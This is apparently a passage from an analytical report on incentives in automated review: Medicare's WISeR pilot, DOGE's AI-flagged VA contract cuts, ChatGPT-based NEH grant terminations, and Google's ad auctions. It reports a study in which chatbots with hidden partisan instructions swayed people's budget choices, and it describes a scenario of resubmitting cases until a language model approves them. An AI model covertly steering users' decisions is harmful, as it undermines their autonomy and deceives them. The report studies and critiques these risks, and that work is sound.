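The last assumption is that resubmissions cost the company nothing to handle. CMS disputes this in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, arguing that companies have a reason to decide correctly the first time because they must pay for every resubmission. In the example, the expected gain from a wrong refusal is $219, so the argument holds if a refusal costs at least $219 more to handle than an approval. A long call between two specialists might cost that much. For an implant priced at $20,000, however, the company would earn $4,850, and the cost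 of a few calls would hardly matter.

WISeR has no penalty for each reversal, so deterrence depends mainly on the quality adjustment and the threat of losing the contract. The adjustment applies to everything a company earns in the quarter, including payment for correct refusals. Suppose a company makes 1,000 correct refusals, worth $242,500 at the top quality score, and then adds enough wrong ones to drop to the lowest band, which cuts its earnings by 10%. If 9.6% of the wrong refusals are reversed, the company needs 123 wrong refusals to recover the loss, and each one after that adds about $197 on average. The adjustment can therefore deter a modest number of wrong refusals but does little to deter a large number. Punctuality also counts towards the score, so a company already in the lowest band for lateness cannot be moved any lower for wrong refusals.

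Losing the contract would hurt much more. If a company expected $10 million in profit from the remaining years, 1,000 wrong refusals worth $219,000 would lose it money on average if they raised the chance of termination by more than 2.2 percentage points. CMS could find a replacement, since 66 companies applied for the six places. But the threat works only if CMS can tell which refusals are wrong and is willing to disrupt the programme by removing the company.

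### Refusals and backlogs in the first months

The best evidence on the early months comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. EFF reports that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and that Virtix refused more than it approved. Comparable rates for all six companies are not public.

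About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. It blamed CMS for refusing to delay the start. A company that approves everything earns nothing, so the payment for refusals cannot explain this plan.

The same payment rule therefore applied both to a company that refused most requests and to one that intended to refuse none. Virtix's rate could be the result of chasing payments, of doctors in Washington sending incomplete requests because they did not yet know the rules, or of poor software. It would help separate these explanations if an ordinary contractor who gained nothing from either answer reviewed a sample of the refused requests again.

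CMS was worried enough to write to four of the companies. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, Newsweek, November 2026) describes the letters.

| Company | Date of letter | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
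| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after a month's extension | None in the released records |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical faults and a late start, and said clinical reviews were unaffected |
| Virtix, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |

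Only the letter to Virtix concerned who was being refused. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that even in that case, the corrective action CMS later required dealt with lateness and did not assess the accuracy of the company's AI.

Delays affected patients too. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Hospitals and doctors lose income when treatments stall, and people who fill in feedback forms often have complaints, so this evidence probably overstates the typical delay. But CMS's own letters confirm serious backlogs.

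Late answers are poor evidence that companies were refusing care for profit, because a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided. The delays fit a rushed launch and weak capacity better. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, and Zyter joined about a month after the others. The payment rule may still have contributed indirectly, because hiring staff to speed up approvals brings in no revenue, and slow answers can reduce payments through the quality score by at most a tenth.

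### Fewer treatments, for reasons nobody has yet separated

Patients in the six states also received less of the targeted care. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a study that used electronic health records to compare the pilot states with the rest of the country from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain, and nearly 20% less of the other treatments studied, than expected from trends elsewhere. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

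Refusals probably account for some of this drop. Some doctors may also have stopped requesting treatments they expected the company to refuse, which is what CMS hoped would happen with wasteful care. A company gains nothing from requests that doctors never send, so the payment rule rewards only one of the ways WISeR can save money.

Delay could also produce a large drop even if everyone was eventually treated. If every patient waited four weeks longer, 4 of the first 26 weeks' worth of treatments would move into the second half of the year, cutting the first-half total by about 15%. The whole drop would come at the beginning, and treatment would then return to its usual rate. The actual drop was largest at the beginning but did not disappear, so delay does not seem to be the whole explanation unless waits were still growing.

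The study cannot show whether the missing care would have helped the patients, which Hannah Neprash, its lead author, calls the key question the team cannot yet answer. Answering it would require following patients for longer, to see whether those who went without treatment had more pain, surgery or emergency department visits. Figures from the second half of 2026 should be more informative than those from the first, because by then the companies had had time to fix their portals and letters.

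### The case for the pilot

CMS starts from an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of US health spending, a figure that covers much more than unnecessary treatment. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Even the higher figure is under 0.6% of Medicare's total 2023 spending of $1.03 trillion. It is still a lot of money, and unnecessary procedures can hurt people. CMS cites a study of Medicare claims which estimated that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

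Evidence from earlier prior authorisation programmes also supports CMS. When it required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, although reviewers had turned some patients down. After CMS began requiring approval for a group of outpatient procedures that includes eyelid surgery and vein treatment, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell by 31%, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. The outpatient figures are weaker evidence because they compare spending before and after the pandemic, with no comparison group.

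These programmes show that prior authorisation can reduce spending without measurable harm, at least for some services. But ordinary contractors with no share in the savings ran those reviews, so the results provide little evidence about the most contentious part of WISeR, which is that reviewers earn more by refusing requests.

The strongest argument for the pilot is that doctors have a financial interest too. Traditional Medicare pays them for each service, so a doctor who recommends an unnecessary injection earns more than one who advises against it. Yaver (2026) sets out this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, while strongly criticising the pilot. A public choice theorist would have no reason to trust the doctor's recommendation more than the company's refusal.

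Doctors and review companies have opposed interests and can check each other if each side finds it worthwhile to contest the other's mistakes. The company reviews every request for a treatment on the list, but doctors check the company less thoroughly because contesting a refusal takes staff time. A clinic might reasonably give up on an injection that earns it $100 if getting approval would take two hours of phone calls. The companies' mistakes are therefore most likely to go uncorrected for cheap treatments and in small practices, where patients may also have fewer alternatives.

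### The clinician's signature

CMS responds to fears about AI mainly by promising, in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, that an appropriately licensed clinician, not a machine, will make any recommendation against coverage. But the participant guide describes the clinician's task as reviewing the request to "confirm that it does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". That wording suggests the clinician often starts from a refusal that a person or software has already proposed.

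EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It is particularly likely when a reviewer has many cases and little time, because agreeing with the software is usually less work than overruling it. Evidence from Michigan suggests that human involvement is a partial safeguard. Officials there reversed nearly half of the fraud findings that staff had taken part in, compared with 85% of those the computer made alone. A human reviewer adds little if the underlying rule is wrong, and the Michigan staff had been using the same faulty method as the software.

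The company also employs the clinician, which is the same weakness found in audits paid for by the firm under audit. In the $1,000 example, the company loses about $219 in expected income when its clinician catches a wrong refusal. The released records do not show any company pressuring its clinicians. Arrow argued that professional ethics restrain physicians whose pay gives them the wrong incentives, and that applies here too. Clinicians may well be more careful than the company would like because they have a licence to protect.

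Clinician review can discourage some refusals even if the clinician always agrees with the software, because the company pays for a review only when it refuses a treatment. If a review takes 15 minutes and the clinician costs $200 an hour, each refusal costs an extra $50. This would discourage wrong refusals of very cheap treatments, but not of most procedures on the list.

CMS could measure how well the clinicians who sign off on refusals catch the software's mistakes, starting with the share of proposed refusals they overturn. A very low share would mean either that the software was accurate or that the clinicians were approving its work without much thought. To find out which, CMS could mix in test requests that clearly meet the coverage rules but are marked for refusal, and count how many the clinicians catch. It could also hide the software's recommendation from some reviewers and compare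 their decisions with those of reviewers who saw it.

The existing audits are supposed to check whether decisions follow Medicare's rules, and the results count toward the quality score. House Democrats have asked CMS when it will share the first audit's findings. Until it does, the public has no independent measure of how often the companies, with or without their clinicians, decide requests incorrectly.

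### Lawsuits, the audit office and Congress

EFF asked CMS for its records on the pilot and sued in March 2026 to get them. It published about 1,000 pages in September, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The documents include the companies' contracts, weekly status reports, doctors' complaints and CMS's letters criticising its contractors.

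The lawsuit exposed problems much faster than anything in Michigan or Australia did, but the letters still took more than seven months to become public, long after the period they described had ended. The records also contain more about the contracts than about the software. EFF had asked for any tests of accuracy or bias in the companies' AI, and in September it wrote that important questions about those systems remained.

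CMS had avoided one check at the start by announcing WISeR in a notice that it did not send to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires a federal agency to send a new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and lets Congress strike the rule down by a special procedure. Four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to look into this in December 2025, and the health department, which includes CMS, replied that the notice was only guidance. In May 2026 GAO decided that it was a rule, because it placed new requirements on doctors and could affect whether Medicare paid their claims.

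The ruling did not stop the pilot, which was already in its fifth month. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The claim that the notice was guidance may have been a sincere legal view, although GAO had rejected the same argument from the health department in earlier cases. Either way, the claim delayed Congress's first vote on the pilot until CMS had signed contracts and companies had built their systems, when stopping it would be more disruptive.

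In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee also approved a spending bill that would have barred the use of federal money to run WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. But Republican senators voted to protect the pilot a month later. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running.

Scrutiny came quickly partly because the hospitals and specialists affected by WISeR were well organised. Unlike the home care patients in Arkansas, they had trade associations, staff who could count the delays and a direct interest in restoring their income. The financial incentive to bill that CMS wanted to restrain also gave them a reason to collect evidence against its contractors. A similar payment rule for services whose providers were poor or scattered would probably attract much less scrutiny.

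As of early December 2026, the pilot is still operating. The temporary spending law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents a chance to attach a ban to its replacement. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, but a repeal would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. EFF found a June 2025 planning document that raised the possibility of including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, some of which patients need urgently.

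## An AI-written list of contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

In spring 2025 a software engineer gave officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) a list of more than 2,000 contracts that a language model had marked for cancellation. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting unit. Unlike the Medicare review companies, he was not paid per cancellation. But public choice theorists have long argued that whoever writes a proposal for others to approve can influence the result, even without being paid for it.

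### Accept it or reject it

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of this power in 1978. In it, others can only accept or reject the agenda setter's proposal, and if they reject it, a fallback outcome called the reversion point takes effect.

Suppose a department spends 140 on contracts. A reviewer thinks that 100 of this buys useful work and 40 is waste, and dislikes underspending and overspending equally. Rejecting a proposal leaves spending at 140, 40 more than the reviewer wants, so the reviewer will accept anything between 60 and 140. A setter who wants to cancel everything proposes 60, or slightly more to avoid a tie. The department then loses 40 of waste and 40 of useful work, even though the reviewer had a veto and used it sensibly.

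If the reviewer wants m and the reversion point is q, the reviewer will accept any proposal from q to 2m − q. The table keeps m at 100 and varies q.

| Spending if the reviewer rejects | What the reviewer will accept | Result with a setter who wants 0 | Result with a setter who wants 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 to 180 | 20 | 180 |
| 60 | 60 to 140 | 60 | 140 |
| 100 | 100 only | 100 | 100 |
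| 140 | 60 to 140 | 60 | 140 |
| 180 | 20 to 180 | 20 | 180 |

In every row, spending ends up as far from 100 as the reversion point was, so the reviewer gains nothing from the right to refuse. The setter has no power when rejection would give the reviewer exactly what they want. Moderate setters also do little damage, since one who wanted 90 would propose 90 and get it, even with a reversion point of 140.

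Romer and Rosenthal focused mainly on officials who want to spend more, like Niskanen's bureaucrats. They tested their model on school budgets in Oregon, where districts needed voters' approval to spend above a base amount. If voters refused, the district could spend only the base, which in some places was too little to keep the schools open. Residents who thought a proposed budget was too high might still vote for it to avoid closing the schools. As the model predicts, districts with these very low bases spent more than their voters' preferences would suggest. The base depended largely on past tax decisions, so it did not simply reflect how much current residents valued schools, although districts with low bases may have differed in other ways.

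### Several proposals in a row

A setter facing a committee can sometimes do better still by making several proposals and choosing each after seeing the last vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies. Call them A, B, C and D. The setter likes A best and D least, and D is the current policy. Three voters rank the policies as follows:

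- Voter 1: D, A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, D, A
- Voter 3: C, D, A, B

The setter has three rounds and proposes C, then B, then A. Each proposal passes, so the committee ends up with A, even though all three voters prefer the original policy, D.

In the first round, the voters can see that accepting C will lead to A. But if they reject C, the setter still has two proposals left and can use them to reach B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they vote for C. Both would do better if they agreed to block every proposal, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement once the next proposal arrives.

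Ali and colleagues prove that a setter always gets a favourite policy in this way if two conditions hold. There must be enough rounds, and for every other policy there must be an alternative that both the setter and a majority of voters prefer. The second condition nearly always holds when a decision covers three or more separate issues, and typically fails with only one or two. It also holds when side payments are added to the decision, unless someone has a veto. The setter needs a deadline too, because voters have much more power if they can reopen the question indefinitely. Ali and colleagues note that a setter without a natural deadline would gain by inventing one.

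A single reviewer who can refuse each item is therefore in a much stronger position than a committee. In the spending example, once the total reaches 60, the reviewer doesn't prefer any lower figure, so further proposals don't help the setter.

### What the language model read

The VA runs 170 hospitals and depends on outside firms for everything from internet connections to blood analysis. In February 2025, Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, who had founded a small e-commerce company and had no experience in government or health care, started at the VA on 17 March. He wrote the first version of his tool the next day, using an AI system to help write the code. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news outlet, obtained the code and the list of contracts it had flagged, which Lavingia called "munchable".

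The tool used older OpenAI models in two passes. The first extracted details such as the contract's number and value, and the second classified the contract as one the VA could or could not do without. Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in a government contract contain little more than summary information. Lavingia said he had to use a model the VA was already paying for.

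The first pass valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. At that value, the 1,100 contracts would have totaled $37 billion, more than half of what the VA awarded in contracts in fiscal year 2024. The correct values were available in a public database.

The main instruction in the second pass was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. ProPublica found that the prompt did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits" or tell the model which services the law requires. The model flagged several contracts for internet service as too far removed from the bedside. It flagged more than 500 contracts as work VA staff could do themselves, while the VA had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut around 80,000 jobs.

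One contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that nurses use to move patients. The model failed to extract any details from it, assumed without evidence that it was for administrative support, and marked it for cancellation, so the tool's own reversion point was, in effect, to cancel.

The prompt also contained notes on mistakes that earlier versions had made, all involving contracts the model had wrongly left off the list. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. If the errors were honest, there should also have been notes about contracts wrongly marked for cancellation, so the one-sided corrections are the best evidence in the VA case that the people behind the list wanted it to be long.

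### The reviewers and what they cancelled

Lavingia sorted the contracts with the flagged ones at the top and passed the list to VA employees. He said no contract ended without human review. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said the staff responsible for the contracts, senior leaders and contracting officials carefully reviewed them at several levels. But many people inside the VA told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions.

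Some reviewers had very little time, at least early in the year. One employee recalled having a few hours to justify keeping a contract. According to an internal email, the justification should be one sentence of no more than 255 characters. Both accounts date from before Lavingia arrived, and ProPublica does not report how long staff had to review his list. The president's 30-day deadline passed on 28 March, less than two weeks after Lavingia started, but the VA was still reviewing contracts in June.

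The best-known cancellations also came before the tool. The VA had already announced that it was ending 585 contracts by 3 March, according to *VA's DOGE Cuts Sting and Will Reduce Efficiency* by POGO, a watchdog group and strong critic of DOGE. The total later fell to 447, and the department restored suicide-prevention services about a week after cancelling them. In June, Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655 cancelled contracts and complained that the VA's lists were incomplete and full of errors, ProPublica reported.

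ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts that were also on the AI list, including contracts for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research and for tools that measure the quality of nursing. This overlap is weak evidence that the tool caused the cancellations. If the VA had picked 655 of its roughly 76,000 contracts at random to cancel, about 17 would have been among the 2,000 that the tool flagged. The true overlap is probably larger than two dozen, because ProPublica had no full list of cancellations, but nobody has shown that the tool chose more than a small share of the contracts the VA ended.

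### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Another case is far better documented because it led to a lawsuit. In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Scholars' associations and individual grantees sued, and a federal court in New York ruled in their favour in May 2026. The judgment in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) draws on the emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony of the people involved.

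NEH staff had first rated grants by how closely they related to subjects that the president's orders opposed, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Fox looked for more grants to cut among those that staff had judged unrelated to those subjects. He pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI", with a yes or no and a reason in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he and Cavanaugh did not read the applications.

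ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, the digitising of old Boston Pops concerts and a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust. Fox testified that he agreed with the answer on the documentary. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

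Yet ChatGPT's answers mostly supplied reasons for the cancellations and did little to determine which grants survived. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, nearly everything the previous administration had awarded, and spared about 40. The cancelled grants included many that nobody had marked as DEI.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. Fox then sent termination notices with McDonald's name on them.

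McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The court ordered the government to rescind the notices but did not order it to pay the grants. Getting that money may require a separate lawsuit in another court.

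### Agenda power, or only haste

At the VA, the evidence for haste is much stronger than the evidence for agenda power. Lavingia built the tool in a day, with a weak model, because he thought it impossible to review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. If VA staff really could keep any contract they chose, the agenda-setter model predicts that they would cancel only the wasteful ones. Few contracts on the list are known to have been cancelled, which fits that prediction.

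The earlier round of cancellations seems to fit the model better. A contract would end unless staff who received a notice objected quickly and briefly. That round led to more cancellations than anyone has traced to the AI list, as one would expect if the reversion point mattered. But DOGE may have picked the easiest contracts first, and the VA says that the 585 contracts also went through a careful review.

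It is also unclear what the people who made the list stood to gain. Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, said they wanted a headline and a "big number" of cancelled contracts, according to Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025). DOGE published a running total of its savings, which POGO says assumed that every cancelled contract would otherwise have reached its maximum price. Such a tally rewards long lists and inflated values, much as Australia's budget process rewarded optimistic forecasts of welfare debts. But Takano and POGO both oppose DOGE, and Lavingia's behaviour does not fit their account well. He published his code with the approval of Elon Musk, who ran DOGE at the time, and said publicly that he had found less waste than he expected. He lost his job after giving an interview about his work.

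In the NEH case, haste was partly a tactic. On 31 March Fox told McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no pressure from the White House and that Fox's claim was a tactic to speed things up. He said DOGE worked fast to stop government employees from delaying. Fox's claim resembles the invented deadline that Ali and colleagues describe, although here it served to cut short McDonald's objections rather than to limit the number of votes.

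Even so, the agenda-setter model understates DOGE's power at the NEH, because the reviewer in the model can say no. Fox told McDonald that the terminations would go ahead that week and invited him to say if he was "no longer interested". McDonald could not have stopped the cancellations by refusing. The court record also points to a motive other than money or promotion, since Fox and Cavanaugh were enforcing a political programme and Fox defended the results under oath. The model works the same way whatever the setter's motives, so the use of agenda power does not show that the setter was selfish.

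### Advice that moves the reviewer

The model treats the reviewer's preferred spending as fixed at 100, but an AI system that explains its recommendations might change that preference. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this on 299 Americans recruited online, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats.

Each participant played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They submitted a first allocation to a chatbot, read its feedback, exchanged three to twenty messages with it, and then made a final allocation. Fisher and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a neutral chatbot or to one with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative. All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old.

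The largest shifts came when the chatbot's politics were the opposite of the participant's. The table gives the average change in each area's share of the money, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
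| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

Participants who recognised that the chatbot was biased moved just as much. Those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less, but Fisher and colleagues could not assign that knowledge at random, so something else may explain the difference.

Shifts of this size would matter more under agenda control than on their own. If advice lowers the reviewer's preferred spending from 100 to 95 while the reversion point stays at 140, the lowest proposal the reviewer will accept falls from 60 to 50, so each one-point shift in the reviewer's preference lets the setter propose spending two points lower.

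The experiment is only loosely comparable to a contract review. The participants had no expertise, weren't spending real money, and knew nobody who would be hurt by their choices, and the chatbots were explicitly instructed to be partisan. A VA contracting officer who has worked with a supplier for years should be harder to sway. But the participants could write any budget they liked, and this freedom to change a proposal did not protect them from the chatbots' influence.

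### Amendments, rival lists and safe defaults

The model's main remedy is to let the reviewer amend the proposal. The reviewer then cuts the 40 of waste, keeps the useful work and ends at 100. The VA says its staff had this right, and McDonald tried to use a similar one for the humanities grants. The right does little good if DOGE can ignore the changes or if nobody has time to make them.

The default determines what happens to contracts that nobody has time to check. Suppose a tool flags 100 contracts, half of them wrongly, and staff can examine only 20 before the deadline. They will find about ten mistakes. If a flagged contract ends unless someone defends it, the other 80 lapse, including about 40 that the department needed. If a contract continues until someone approves its cancellation, the department loses no useful contracts but keeps about 40 wasteful ones. It can cancel those the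 following month, but rebuilding a closed service may take much longer.

Keeping every contract by default is safe only if reviewers decide on each one separately. If they must vote on the whole list at once, the result is the same as in the opening example, where they accept spending of 60 because they don't want it to stay at 140.

Courts are partly settling the default for grants. McMahon noted that the law creating the NEH ties consequences for a grantee to that grantee's own failures, as judged by the chairperson. A federal judge in Massachusetts has also declared that a termination clause does not let agencies cancel awards for not fitting new priorities. The government has asked to pause that decision while it appeals, according to Law360's *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*.

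A rival list could help reviewers who lack the time to write their own. If one author proposes 60 and another proposes 90, the reviewer in the example chooses 90, and the first author has to offer something closer to 100 to win. A language model can produce a second list with little extra work. An agency could ask it for the best case for keeping each contract, then have staff first review the contracts where the arguments for canceling and keeping were about equally persuasive. This would help little if both lists were based on only the first 2,500 words of each contract.

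The NEH already had a rival list in its staff's ratings. That list failed as a check because Fox combined the two lists himself and looked for more cuts among the grants that staff had cleared. Competing lists restrain an agenda setter only when the reviewer decides between them.

Disclosure through the court worked, but slowly. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record. After the judge ordered it to supply the rest, it produced about 3,700 more, which included the first evidence that Fox had used ChatGPT. The final ruling came 13 months after the terminations. The VA tool's flaws became public less than three months after Lavingia wrote it, because a source gave ProPublica the code and the list of flagged contracts. Lavingia had also put a version of the code online, and some VA contractors who saw it wrote to him, hoping to keep their contracts. Publication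 may therefore have a drawback, since a supplier who knows the prompt has a reason to put the words "direct patient care" in the first few pages of its contract.

### Rules that the next government inherits

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that the obvious response to both cases can become dangerous when power changes hands. That response is to require agencies to document their AI tools, apply fixed criteria and give a reviewable reason for each decision. Language models give uncertain answers, so an agency that wants to use them lawfully has to add thresholds, exceptions and standard records. These make violations easier to spot, but they also create a stable boundary between what passes review and what triggers scrutiny, and a later government can study that boundary from the inside.

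Peterson's formal model has three stages. Lawmakers first set safeguards, such as who may use the system and how people can challenge its decisions. Agencies under pressure to modernise then choose how widely to automate and how far to standardise the criteria. Finally, a successor takes over. With some probability, the successor wants to weaken democratic checks, and can do so either openly or within the rules. Some actions are clearly legal and some clearly illegal, but many are contestable, and a hostile successor searches these for any that the review process will approve.

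Three results follow. First, the inherited system becomes worth exploiting beyond a certain threshold. Second, when the rules already deter blatant violations, making decisions both easier to audit and more standardised can raise the risk, because what insiders learn outweighs the added deterrence. Third, a government that automates during a crisis may find it hard to reverse the change enough to get back below the threshold.

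Peterson illustrates the danger with a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents. In a traditional agency, the leader must persuade many officials to bend the rules and give consistent explanations, and some will refuse or talk to the press. If a language model reviewed cases instead, loyal staff could resubmit a case until the model approved it.

This theory has no data behind it, and the NEH case does not directly support it. DOGE bypassed the endowment's system of expert panels and council advice instead of finding a clever way to work within it, and its spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale" helped to lose the case. But a later administration could read McMahon's ruling as a list of mistakes to avoid. It could have the chairperson approve the list, drop that column and ask a language model to write 1,400 individual letters, each citing the grantee's own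 paperwork. Courts value individual reasons partly because an official who must write one has to look at the case, which is no longer true when software can write them all in an afternoon.

Peterson argues for keeping decisions visible to overseers while making it harder for insiders to learn where the line for approval falls, and does not conclude that governments should give up on audits or standard procedures. One way to do both would be to log every attempt to get a decision through review, including the failures, and send the log to an auditor outside the executive's control. The auditor could then tell a case that passed on its ninth try from one that passed on its first. The auditor would still have to remain in place after the change of government.

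## Google's ad auctions

Google sells advertising space beside its search results by auction, and its software runs a new auction whenever someone searches for a term that advertisers have bid on. Google writes the rules, sees every bid, calculates what each advertiser owes and keeps the money, apart from what it pays partners such as Apple to send it searches. Niskanen's budget-seeking official had to find a way to spend a surplus, whereas a company that raises a price by adjusting a formula has almost no extra costs and keeps most of the increase as profit.

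People often argue that companies have more reason than government agencies to treat people well, because a company's customers, unlike an agency's clients, can go elsewhere. Google's ad auctions are a good test of this claim because two federal courts have examined them using internal documents and sworn testimony.

### How a search ad gets its price

An advertiser chooses search terms, such as "running shoes", and bids the most it will pay for a click. Google earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, so it also uses a machine-learned model to predict how likely the person searching is to click each ad. In a simplified version of the auction, Google multiplies each bid by this probability and shows the ad with the highest score.

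Suppose a shoe shop and a department store both want the only slot on the page.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | $10 | 5% | 0.50 |
| Department store | $12 | 3% | 0.36 |

The shoe shop wins despite its lower bid. It pays the smallest amount that would still have won, which is 0.36 ÷ 0.05, or $7.20 a click. This is a second-price auction, because the runner-up determines what the winner pays. With one slot, an advertiser does best by bidding exactly what a click is worth to it, since a lower bid risks losing the slot and does not reduce the price. With several slots, as on a real results page, this is only roughly true. Google's actual formula also includes the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to.

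The shoe shop knows that it bid $10 and paid $7.20, but it does not know the store's bid or Google's prediction for either ad. If Google raised its prediction for the store's ad from 3% to 4%, the shop would pay $9.60. The shop could not tell from its bill whether Google had improved the model or raised the prediction to make more money.

### Why the winner cannot check

The auctioneer's temptation to cheat is easier to see in an auction without predictions. Two people send sealed bids of 10 and 6 for one item, and the winner should pay the second-highest bid, 6. The auctioneer, who alone has seen both bids, reports that the second-highest was 9 and collects 3 more. The winner cannot detect the lie, because an honest auctioneer would also have charged 9 if the rival had bid 9.

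*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) assumes that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. A departure from the rules is safe if every bidder's experience has an innocent explanation, meaning that it could have happened under the rules given some set of bids from the others. An auction is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe departure. The paper cites an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging an elderly customer his full postal bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. It also quotes a 2017 newsletter on online advertising, which reported that some auctioneers raised the minimum price after the bids came in.

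In a sealed auction, each bidder acts once, without learning anything about the others. In a strategy-proof auction, bidders do best by bidding their true limit, whatever anyone else does. Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction designed to earn the seller as much as possible can be any two of sealed, strategy-proof and credible, but not all three. The proof assumes that only winners pay and that bidders' limits are independent and drawn from the same distribution.

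| Format | Sealed | Strategy-proof | Credible | With limits of 10 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No | The winner should pay 6, but the auctioneer can safely charge up to 10 |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes | The winner pays their own bid, which they will have set below 10 |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes | The price climbs until one bidder drops out at 6, and the other pays about 6 |

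In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it knows what it should be charged. But bidders have to guess how far below their limit they can bid without losing.

An ascending auction is credible because the auctioneer does not know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose a bidder's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. When the rival drops out at 6, the auctioneer can sell for 6 or invent another bidder to push the price to 9. The remaining bidder's limit is between 6 and 12, so there is a 50% chance that they will quit before 9 and leave the item unsold. Pushing the price up therefore brings in 4.50 on average, less than the 6 from selling immediately. If the rival had dropped out at 3, pushing the price to 6 would have brought in more on average than selling at 3, so the auctioneer has to set a minimum price of 6 from the start.

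Akbarpour and Li point out that some internet ad auctions must finish in milliseconds, which is too fast for several rounds of bidding. An operator that wants to earn as much as possible must therefore choose between a first-price auction and a second-price auction, which requires bidders to trust the operator.

Cheating earns an auctioneer much less once bidders expect it. If two bidders are each willing to pay at most some amount between 0 and 12, and there is no minimum price, an honest second-price auction brings in 4 on average. An auctioneer who secretly charges trusting winners their full bid gets 8. But bidders who expect this will bid half their limit, as they would in a first-price auction, and the average falls back to 4. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) adds that bidders may stay away, which would leave the auctioneer worse off than before. The gain from cheating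 lasts only while bidders trust the auctioneer or cannot detect the cheating.

### Sealed commitments

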